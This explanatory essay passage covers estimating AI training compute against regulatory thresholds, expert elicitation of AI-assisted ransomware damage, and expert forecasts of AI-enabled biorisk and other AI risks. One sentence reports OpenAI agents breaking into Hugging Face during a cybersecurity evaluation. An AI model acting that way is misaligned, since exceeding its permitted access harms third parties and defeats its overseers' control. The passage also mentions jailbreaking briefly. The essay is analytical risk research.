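The statement covers only released models. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan's charts also include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model above the law's compute threshold, whether or not they have released it, so an unreleased model could determine whether a company has duties under the law.

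Anthropic may also have used compute to make training data. In a joint article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI describes distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute. The usual count includes the student's training but leaves out the teacher's. If a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and a student with 5 × 10^25, the student counted alone is below California's threshold, although nobody could have made it with so little compute without the teacher.

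Counting rules also differ on synthetic data. The AI Act counts the compute used to generate it, but President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, did not, and Epoch's database doesn't either. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, which Epoch and its co-writers call an unusually large share. McCandlish's clarification about post-training doesn't show which of these rules Anthropic followed.

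### Why the errors ran the same way

The simplest explanation is that algorithms improved. According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that algorithmic progress had come to dominate the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to a model's abilities than pretraining loss is. If so, a model's capabilities also no longer show how much compute was used to train it.

The benchmark method makes the direction of the error easy to see. Suppose that a new model gets $g$ times as much out of each operation as the older models used to fit the curve. It then scores as well as an older model with $g$ times its compute, and the method returns

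$$\hat{C} = g \times C$$

In the earlier example, a score of 75% implied 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If the new model's algorithms are three times as efficient as those of the models used to fit the curve, its training took only about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below California's threshold. Adding more benchmarks won't remove this error, because better algorithms raise the scores on most of them. Epoch tries to limit the error by fitting the curve only to models of similar efficiency. For the leading models of 2024, it used models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This works only while developers of efficient models still publish their training compute, and the closed models may since have become more efficient than every model available for the comparison.

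Reinforcement learning causes a particularly large error of this kind. Epoch and its co-writers compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which was probably the same model with extra training in reasoning and more time to answer. The score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used for pretraining. If older models needed ten times the compute for the same gain, the benchmark method would give a tenfold increase in training compute when the true increase was probably under 10%. IT之家 reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, yet their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

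*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capability depends on training compute. The scale can show that a model is more capable than its predecessor, but the compute has to be estimated separately. Pretraining loss isn't a reliable measure of compute either, since better algorithms and data also lower it. The evaluation organisation METR estimated that OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, with no matching acceleration in capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anyone who estimated compute from that decline using the earlier relationship between loss and compute would probably have inferred an enormous increase in compute.

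Extrapolating from the growth of past runs has also led people to overestimate compute. Each new GPT generation had taken about a hundred times as much compute as the last, which would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP. But Transformer reports that Epoch estimates GPT-5 took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI had found ways to improve its models with less compute, and it needed many of its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Outsiders who know how many chips a company owns can work out the most compute a run could have used. If they treat that limit as their best guess, any error will be an overestimate.

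Better algorithms don't fully explain the overestimates. A hardware estimate with the right chips, duration and utilisation is correct however good the algorithms are. Nesov based his figure for Opus on assumptions about prices, utilisation and model size, so if his later correction was in the right direction, the original error had other causes. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believed it trained more efficiently than its competitors. If it did, people who overestimated Claude's training compute may have overestimated other companies' by less.

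A shared upward error distorts the probabilities from confident estimates the most. Suppose that best guesses have been three times too high. Dividing the guess of 2 × 10^26 by three cuts the probability of being above California's threshold from 85% to 27% for a confident estimate, from 69% to 39% for a likely one and from 63% to 42% for a speculative one. The confident estimate's probability falls furthest because its narrow band leaves little room for an error that nobody allowed for.

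### Whether to lower the line to 10^25

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish argued that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that it will miss more of them as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms. He said the higher threshold had already failed to cover the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. He also said that Anthropic can't see other developers' training figures, so his claim about the incident presumably relies on an outside estimate or on something OpenAI had said.

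Anthropic was promoting a policy when it released the figures, which is a reason to check them. But the policy would also burden Anthropic. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect it more than most other developers, because an efficient company has more models between 10^25 and 10^26.

Epoch had reached a different conclusion in 2025 by extrapolating from trends in spending, chips and the number of models. It projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Its projections for 2030 were 235, 61 and 528, respectively. Epoch concluded that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

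The two recommendations conflict because they assume different purposes. A threshold meant to cover only the few largest models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. If the aim is to cover every model above some level of ability, the threshold has to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach that level with less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year, a threshold of 10^26 has to fall to 10^25 in about two years to cover the same ability. McCandlish's case is therefore strong if the purpose is to cover dangerous abilities, though a threshold that needs changing every few months would be hard to write into a statute. He also wanted regulators to consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

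The number of extra models may matter less than it seems. Anthropic's proposal applies only to large developers, which would exclude many of the models in these forecasts. Heim and Koessler want compute thresholds to trigger notification and further scrutiny, the results of which would determine the safeguards. Under their approach, a company whose harmless model crosses the threshold would have to do some paperwork and testing but could still release it.

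Lowering the threshold would also make some estimates more decisive. If Nesov's revised figure of 7.3 × 10^25 for Opus 4.x is accurate to within a factor of ten, the model has a 41% chance of being above 10^26 and a 92% chance of being above 10^25. But estimators would then have the same difficulty classifying smaller models near the new threshold.

Epoch's projection starts from its database, so if its figures for closed models are too high, its counts of models above a compute threshold are probably too high as well. Epoch also based its scenarios partly on a March 2025 elicitation, in which it asked 13 of its staff for a median and an 80% interval for the cost of the largest training run in 2028 and for the number of models close to the largest run in 2027. The chosen scenarios roughly matched the average answers. Because the staff work from the same data, their answers provide little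 independent check on it.

Even if the estimates are unbiased, counting the best guesses above a threshold is a poor way to estimate how many models exceed it. For example, ten models might each have a best guess of 7 × 10^25 FLOP, with an error within a factor of ten. None of the best guesses is above 10^26 FLOP, but each model has a 40% chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP, so the expected number is four. If the errors come from a shared assumption, the true number may be close to zero or close to ten.

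### Better estimates or compulsory disclosure

Requiring a company to disclose a fact it already has is far more effective than finding a better way to guess it. A provider's figure under the Commission's guidelines has a margin of 30%, while an estimate with Epoch's best grade can be off by a factor of three. Better statistics can't close that gap, because most of the missing information is about chips, tokens and parameters, which the developer could supply.

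The main objection to disclosure is commercial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as admitting that publishing the losses of OpenAI's models gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this, and McCandlish made a similar judgement about Anthropic's compute. Disclosure is voluntary, however, so companies that judge otherwise can stay silent. A confidential report to a regulator avoids most of the commercial harm, but the public must then rely on the regulator's checks.

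If developers had to disclose only a single total, they could still count compute in different ways. A more useful report would list the compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and any teacher model separately, and give the precision of the arithmetic. A regulator could then apply its own definition and recalculate the totals if that definition changed. Epoch and its co-authors add that nobody yet understands well how these kinds of compute contribute to a model's abilities. Regulators could use complete figures to identify the models above a threshold, but the figures would not establish whether the threshold is set at the right level.

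Outside estimates would remain useful for deciding which developers to question. The Commission can already demand documents, and because a request is a much milder step than restricting a model, even a modest probability can justify one. For example, a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP gives a 37% chance that a model is above 10^26, which is enough to justify a request for documents but not a penalty. If regulators published the true figures after a few years, estimators could use them as calibration questions to check whether their estimates still tend to be too high.

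Disclosure helps least when a developer hides a training run altogether. backslashN worried that the December figures undermine proposals for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a hidden cluster could be smaller than planners assumed. Nesov thought that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. Anthropic has not disclosed the compute used to train Fable 5.0, but Nesov guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If that is right and newer algorithms are three times as efficient, matching the model would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

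## A nine-expert panel on AI-assisted ransomware

In 2025 the research organisation SaferAI asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would increase the losses from one kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a company's files, steal copies and demand money. Nobody has a record of the answers, as Anthropic does of the compute it used to train its models. Criminals don't publish how often they fail, and the experts also had to consider AI systems that didn't exist yet. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) turned the experts' estimates into estimates of yearly damage.

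In this scenario, criminal groups of about ten people, with resources of about a million dollars, attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. The study covers nine scenarios, and human experts estimated the effect of AI only for this one. Language models simulated the experts for the other eight, an approach that Lorenz and Fritz also tested.

### The baseline without AI

The study calculates yearly damage as a product of four factors:

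$$\text{yearly damage} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

$N$ is the number of criminal groups, $A$ is the number of attacks each group attempts per year, $P$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attack. The organisers first estimated each factor for a world in which criminals get no useful help from AI.

| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
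|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Ransom per successful attack, in dollars | 50,000 | 165,000 | 400,000 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack, in dollars | 300,000 | 650,000 | 1,500,000 |

The 6.4% probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the separate steps in an attack. The ransom figure allows for the roughly 70% of victims who don't pay.

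To estimate the number of groups, the organisers started from about 700 "affiliates", who carry out attacks with software supplied by larger criminal organisations. They assumed that about 200 of these were groups of the right size and that 40% of those attacked companies of the right size. Of the remaining groups, they assumed that 40% both locked and stole data, and that 29% of those used the scenario's way of breaking in. That leaves about nine groups, which they rounded to ten. Lower and higher shares gave the estimates of 1 and 40.

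A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind of review. The researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person and estimates of a world without AI. Researchers can't run the same test on estimates of the effect of future AI systems, because nobody knows the right values to replace with wrong ones.

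Multiplying the most likely values gives

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times 0.8 \text{ million} \approx 102 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

This is a rough check and probably understates the average, because the ranges extend much further above the most likely values than below them. For counts and costs, the study uses a PERT distribution, a humped curve with a minimum $a$, a peak $m$ and a maximum $b$, whose mean is $(a + 4m + b)/6$. For the number of groups, a curve from 0 to 69 with its peak at 10 matches the stated 95th percentile of 40 and has a mean of 18. (Its 5th percentile is about 3 instead of the stated 1, because the curve can't go below zero.) A curve from 20 to 750 fits the number of attempts and has a mean of 262. If the factors are independent, using these two means instead of the most likely values raises the yearly damage from 102 million to about 240 million dollars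 without any change in the experts' estimates.

### The IDEA protocol

SaferAI used the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi procedure, to estimate what AI would change. The letters stand for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the material and answers alone.
2. The experts discuss each other's answers and reasons.
3. Each expert gives a second, final answer alone.
4. The organisers combine the second answers mathematically.

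The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording, share evidence and make the experts examine their reasoning. They don't have to agree, because the last step can combine answers that remain far apart. The experts hear each other's reasons, which Dalkey's students were mostly not given, but a live discussion can also give the most persuasive speaker more influence.

For each question, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values. Experts on the ice-sheet panel gave values at fixed percentiles instead. Letting experts choose their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

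The organisers need the fourth part to interpret the other three. Suppose two experts both estimate that there would be between 10 and 60 criminal groups, with a best guess of 20, but one is 80% confident in the range and the other 60%. If the remaining probability is split equally above and below the range, the first expert sees a 10% chance of more than 60 groups and the second a 20% chance.

The experts answered for AI systems at different levels of ability. The organisers defined each level by the hardest task a system could solve on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The two benchmarks were Cybench, which consists of 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench, which consists of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues define the "hardest" task as one where the system solves it and all easier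 tasks more than nine times in ten, but usually fails at anything harder. A typical question would be how many groups would carry out such attacks if they had unrestricted use of a system at a given level.

In each of the two rounds, every expert had to give 200 numbers in answer to 50 questions, which covered five tasks for each of ten factors. SaferAI invited 43 experts and nine accepted. They answered in their own time and met between the rounds in an online workshop led by people with strong forecasting records.

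### From 200 numbers to one distribution

The analysts fit a PERT distribution to each answer about a count or cost, and a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, to each answer about a probability. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with random inputs. Each run picks one of the nine experts at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and multiplies the values as in the formula above.

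Suppose a run picks an expert who thinks AI of a certain ability would raise the most likely number of groups from 10 to 20. It then draws 27 from that expert's curve. If the other draws equal the baseline values, the run gives yearly damage of about $276 million. The next run might pick an expert who expects no new groups. Thousands of such results form the distribution of yearly damage for AI of that ability.

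Taking all the values in a run from the same expert makes a large difference. In a panel of two, for example, one expert might think that AI would double each of the four factors, and the other that it would change none of them. The first expects 16 times the baseline damage and the second expects no change. If each run uses one expert, the average is 8.5 times the baseline. If the simulation picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only $1.5^4$, or about 5.1 times the baseline, and most runs would use a combination of values that neither expert believes.

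This preserves the connections between one person's opinions, but it doesn't capture how the factors affect each other in the world. At baseline, ten groups make 2,000 attempts and succeed 128 times. If AI attracts ten less-skilled groups that succeed in 2% of their attempts, the total rises to 168. Someone who doubled the number of groups and left the success rate at 6.4% would get 256. An expert can allow for this by lowering the average success rate, but has to remember the newcomers when answering that separate question.

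### What the nine experts disagreed about

The experts' answers varied much more for counts and costs than for probabilities. As the benchmark tasks became harder, the spread grew for counts and costs but stayed about the same for probabilities. Murray and colleagues think this growth partly reflects real uncertainty about what solving advanced tasks implies, but they also point out that a probability can't exceed 1, which limits how much the estimates can vary.

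The experts estimated five of the steps in an attack, whose baseline probabilities were 50%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 80%. Because no probability can exceed 100%, AI's effect on these steps could raise the overall probability from 6.4% to at most about 59%, or roughly ninefold. An expert who believes that AI would transform these attacks can't express a larger effect through the five steps, whereas estimates of the number of groups or attempts have no upper limit. The smaller spread for probabilities is therefore weak evidence that the experts understood those factors better.

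At the workshop, the experts explained some of the differences between their estimates. Several doubted that AI would bring in many new groups, because newcomers need money and a reputation as well as technical skill. Others expected new groups to work without the established criminal organisations. The experts also differed on the number of attempts. Some thought AI would take over the most time-consuming work, while others thought groups would hold back to avoid attracting attention. The probability that a victim pays was among the most disputed estimates, because the experts couldn't tell whether a system that is good at programming would also be good at negotiating.

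The experts also differed in how consistently they expressed more uncertainty when their best guesses were further from the group's average. For each expert, the analysts calculated the rank correlation between the width of the expert's ranges and the distance of their best guesses from that average. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

The measure compares experts with each other, so it doesn't test calibration, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth. They suggest that those with low values may be systematically overconfident or underconfident. That is possible, but an expert who knows something the others don't also has good reason to give a narrow range far from the average. The width also doesn't account for the fourth part of the question, so a range an expert is 60% sure of counts the same as an equally wide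 range the expert is 95% sure of.

Two answers look like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of it. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks on one factor, although a system that solves the hardest task can by definition also solve the easier ones. Each round had 50 questions, so some lapses of attention were likely. Calibration questions might have shown whose ranges deserved less trust, but the simulation weighted all nine experts equally.

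The resulting distribution of damage had a long upper tail, which grew heavier as the assumed AI became more capable. More than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean, which was therefore well above the median, as in the Livermore earthquake estimates.

### Two groups and a gap of 16.6 points

Nine people may not represent the opinions of cybersecurity experts in general. An earlier pilot suggests how much the estimates could depend on who is chosen and on their discussion. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked seven experts about a single step, a criminal group's development of working malicious software. The experts were told that the probability of success without AI was 25%, then estimated the probability with each of five AI systems, each able to solve a harder Cybench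 task than the last.

The organisers split the experts into two groups to keep the discussions manageable, and gave both the same material. Each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read and answer, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. The table shows the average final answers.

| Time the fastest human team needed for the task | Group A | Group B | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
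| 7 minutes | 28.3% | 27.0% | 1.3 |
| 42 minutes | 41.5% | 27.7% | 13.8 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 39.0% | 30.0% | 9.0 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 58.3% | 33.0% | 25.3 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 71.7% | 38.0% | 33.7 |

The average gap is 16.6 points. For the hardest task, Group A expected AI to nearly triple the probability of success, while Group B expected AI to raise it by about half. If a rule called for safeguards once the probability passed 50%, Group A's answers would trigger it at the fourth task, and Group B's would not trigger it for any task.

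On the fourth task, answers converged within each group while the two groups moved further apart. Group A's answers ranged from 40% to 60% at first and from 55% to 60% at the end. Group B's two answers moved from 32% and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. If the organisers had held only one of these discussions, they would have seen a panel converge and had no sign that another panel could converge on a different estimate.

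The groups were far too small to show that discussion caused the gap. Only three people in Group A and two in Group B answered the last three questions, and Group B's members may have been more sceptical from the start. The analysis also excluded two of the seven experts because they had misunderstood the question. But discussion did influence at least one expert in Group B, who wrote that, after the discussion, they should think less about whether a task was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

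The groups disagreed mainly about how much a system that can solve such difficult problems would help criminals. Group A argued that it would help many of them greatly because their skills are limited. Group B replied that competition puzzles are isolated, while real attacks involve many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use an AI system well. Both groups accepted the same test result, so more puzzles of the same kind would not have settled the argument. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and suggest that it may be a larger source of uncertainty than a lack of measurements.

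### From a benchmark score to real losses

The ransomware study has the same gap, starting with what a score means. The experts gave estimates for hypothetical systems that solve every task up to a certain difficulty and almost nothing beyond it. Real systems don't follow the difficulty order so closely. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues used came from an OpenAI coding agent that found five of the flaws. In their difficulty ranking of 47 tasks, those five were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41.

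To place this agent on the experts' scale, they added the five ranks, which gives 113. They then looked for the highest $n$ for which the ranks from 1 to $n$ add up to no more than 113:

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + 14 = 105, \qquad 1 + 2 + \cdots + 15 = 120$$

They therefore treated the agent as able to solve tasks 1 to 14, although it had solved only two of them, and as unable to solve the three hardest tasks it had in fact solved.

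The human panel had considered only five of the 47 tasks, so the analysts needed the hardest of those five that was no harder than the task ranked 14th. They chose one that is ranked 13th in their text but 16th in their table. If the table is right, they should have chosen the task ranked third, and the panel's estimates used for the AI of October 2025 apply to a more capable system than the rule allows.

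The next step is to infer a system's effect on each factor from its ability. The two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, are closely related to the work involved in some factors, but neither has much to do with the size of the ransom a company pays. Murray and colleagues used Cybench for that factor and admitted that the two are probably not strongly correlated. The experts' estimates rose more steeply with BountyBench tasks than with Cybench tasks. BountyBench may be more relevant to real attacks, or its five tasks may have covered a wider range of difficulty.

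Uplift studies could test part of this inference, but only for existing AI and with participants who may differ from criminals. They wouldn't show how many new criminal groups would form or how often those groups would attack.

The last step, which infers yearly losses from the four factors, could in principle be checked against actual losses. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues suggest that if a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and none appears, the modellers should review it. But the model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond, so if losses stay flat, the experts may have overestimated what AI can do, safeguards may have worked, or companies may have improved their security. A smaller increase would be hard to detect, since the baseline range for the number of groups alone runs from 1 to 40.

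Asking the experts directly for total yearly damage would avoid some of these steps and let them account for defenders' reactions and the possibility that higher profits attract more attackers. But each expert might imagine a different chain of events, and nobody could see where their answers diverged. Murray and colleagues recognise that narrow questions are easier to answer, but that the parts may not add up to a coherent scenario. Organisers could ask both kinds of question and investigate when an expert's direct answer differs greatly from the product of that expert's separate answers.

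### Why publish numbers that nobody should rely on?

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but they published them in detail because numbers let critics identify what they disagree with. If a report says that AI will "significantly" increase ransomware losses, two readers can both agree while one is thinking of a 20% increase and the other of a twentyfold one.

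The baseline for the number of groups is an example. The 40% share of groups that both lock and steal data came from one of several conflicting sources. According to another, 83% of ransomware cases involved stolen data. A critic who thinks 83% is the better figure can put it into the calculation and get about 19 groups instead of nine. Someone else can object that the 83% includes criminals who steal data without locking it, which gives the two a specific question to investigate.

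The danger is that people will repeat the final figure without the reasons or the range. Murray and colleagues consider the results better suited to comparing risks and setting priorities. Some comparisons are safer. If the baseline number of groups and the experts' estimates for AI-assisted attacks are both double the true values, the ratio between them is still correct. But the ratio is wrong if the experts misjudged what a benchmark score implies.

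### Setting a risk threshold on the output

A regulator could use a better-tested version of this method to turn a limit on harm into a benchmark score that triggers action. For example, the methodology paper says the method could support the claim that if a system scores above a certain level, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed a billion dollars. Aviation already has a numerical limit of this sort, which requires that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

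The regulator would first set a limit on the damage that AI adds to the baseline, and decide how likely exceeding that limit must be to call for action. Suppose the limit is 500 million dollars a year, and the simulated probabilities of exceeding it at the five levels of AI ability are 2%, 6%, 14%, 35% and 60%. A rule that requires action at a probability of 10% would take effect at the third level. A rule that requires 90% would put the burden of proof on the regulator, and would not take effect even at the fifth level, where the damage would more likely than not exceed the limit.

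Each of the nine equally weighted experts supplies about 11% of the simulated runs, so one who is certain that the limit will be exceeded can trigger a 10% rule alone. An expert who is certain that it won't be exceeded can block a 90% rule, because the other eight supply only 89% of the runs. This is another reason for regulators to publish each expert's exceedance probability along with the pooled one.

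Whoever sets the limit should also say whether it applies to expected damage or to the damage in a particular year. The simulation estimates expected damage, the average over possible outcomes. A 1% yearly chance of losing $50 billion is an expected loss of $500 million a year, although on average no loss occurs in 99 years out of 100. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such rare extremes hard to estimate and that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability of exceeding a given loss. A limit on total cyber damage would also require estimates for many scenarios besides this one.

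A developer could use the same output to work out how strong its safeguards need to be. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the risk by the probability that attackers get unrestricted access to the system. They left this factor out of the study because attackers could still get around most safeguards. If full access would add $500 million of damage a year and the limit is $100 million, the safeguards would have to reduce that probability to 20%. The developer could test its safeguards directly against that figure, but the $500 million estimate would still depend on how the experts interpreted a benchmark score.

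## Expert panels on the probability of AI-related catastrophe

SaferAI's nine experts estimated separate steps in an attack. Two larger panels directly estimated the probability of catastrophe, a rate that cannot be observed. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published 68 people's estimates of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. In 2026 researchers led from MIT and the University of Queensland published a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. The 2025 panel also made a forecast about AI that could be checked by measurement.

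### The yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Both groups estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without any stated assumption and then assuming that AI had reached a given ability by early 2026. The table shows some of the specialists' median estimates.

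| Assumption | Median yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None stated | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology task | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the package of safeguards, developers would keep their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into answering forbidden requests). The law would also require companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen their customers and orders. Based on the median estimates, the package would remove about 90% of the increase in risk.

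The superforecasters' results were similar. The institute's chart gives a 95% confidence interval for each median, but that interval shows only how precisely a sample of 46 specialists estimates the median answer among all such specialists. It would shrink if the institute recruited more people, even if they disagreed just as much.

### A forecast that came true years early

Most of the panel also expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030. The institute then worked with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio to compare AI with real teams. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could match the top-performing virologists.

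This affects the 0.3% baseline, because anyone estimating the risk for 2028 had to guess what AI would be able to do by then. Let $q$ be the probability an expert gave to AI matching the virologists by early 2026, and let $r$ be the yearly risk if it did not. For an expert whose answers equalled the two medians,

$$0.3\% = q \times 1.5\% + (1-q) \times r$$

Since $r$ can't be negative, $q$ can't be more than 20%. If $r$ was 0.2%, $q$ was about 8%. Such an expert gave at least four-fifths of the weight to a future that did not happen, and by their own figures should have moved to 1.5% on learning the result. (The formula holds for one person's answers. It need not hold for a panel's medians, because a different person can be in the middle on each question.)

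The missed date shows that the panel misjudged the speed of AI progress, but not that 1.5% is the right figure or that the panel's risk estimates were too low. The risk also depends on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and how often they would fail, and a virology test measures neither. An expert who sees AI pass the test five years early might conclude that AI is more dangerous than expected, or that the test was easier than it looked, which would be a reason to lower the 1.5%. Asking the same people again would show which conclusion they drew, and the institute planned to do so, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh.

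### A trial with the opposite surprise

In a later survey by the institute, a different panel of forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from the summer of 2025, some of which had their biosecurity safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with the predictions of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

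| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a small benefit from AI. A rough 95% interval for the effect runs from 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better. The panel's medians implied a gain of about 15 points, well outside that range.

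The institute's forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors make sense if a high test score translates poorly into practical help, which is the "inference gap" that Murray and colleagues encountered in the ransomware study. The errors bias a risk estimate in opposite directions, so correcting only the first would probably make the estimate too high.

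The superforecasters came closest to the result and the virologists were furthest from it. But Parry and colleagues found no significant difference at the 5% level in any of their comparisons between groups, and they draw no firm conclusion about which kind of expertise is better.

### How far apart the forecasters were

The same 77 people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, this time including outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. AI had already matched the virologists when the panel made these estimates, but the median was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. This suggests that AI's passing the test had not persuaded people in the field to raise their estimates fivefold. Because the panels differed, it doesn't show that the earlier specialists failed to update their estimates.

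The forecasters' estimates varied widely around the median. A quarter of them gave 0.005% or less and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the quartiles differ by a factor of 200. If a policy set its limit at 0.1% a year, the median estimate would exceed it, even though at least a quarter of the panel put the risk at a twentieth of that limit or less.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately still disagreed widely. Their median estimate was 0.18%, and their quartiles, 0.01% and 0.725%, differed by a factor of more than 70. Weighting forecasters by their performance, as Cooke's classical model does, would have lowered the pooled estimate somewhat but left most of the disagreement.

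Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the answers moved much closer together. But the forecasters had also seen each other's predictions, and the institute had no group that saw only the predictions or only the results, so it could not tell how much each contributed to the narrowing. Only the results were new evidence about the world, and they were evidence about laboratory skill rather than how often outbreaks happen.

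The forecasters also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%. By their estimates, a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double the risk.

One careful estimator's range can be as wide as the spread of answers across a panel. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from six factors, such as the number of people with the necessary training and the share of attacks that would spread. His estimate was 0.15% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 1.4%. If AI could coach people in both laboratory work and planning, it rose to 1.0%, with a range from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters gave similar medians of 0.1% and 0.6%, but they answered while reviewing his analysis,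 so their agreement is weaker support than the same figures from people who had not seen it.

### The Delphi study of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), by a team from MIT and Queensland, covered a much wider range of risks, from unfair discrimination to weapons. The team emailed people from a database of authors, conference attendees and referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form and approached others through professional networks. The first two methods reached 826 people, of whom 163 completed the survey. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research.

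Participants said which risks they had expertise in and rated only those, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. Before revising their answers, participants saw histograms of the panel's ratings, other experts' anonymous comments and an AI-written summary of those comments. The organisers filled in each person's earlier answers to save time, which also made it easy to leave those answers unchanged.

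For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. They did this for two scenarios. "Business as usual" assumed no further measures aimed specifically at AI, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumed that governments and organisations made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The points an expert put on "catastrophic" are that expert's probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues report the mean of these probabilities.

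With business as usual, the mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was at least 5% for all 24 and stayed above 10% for five: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power.

| Risk | Business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
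| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
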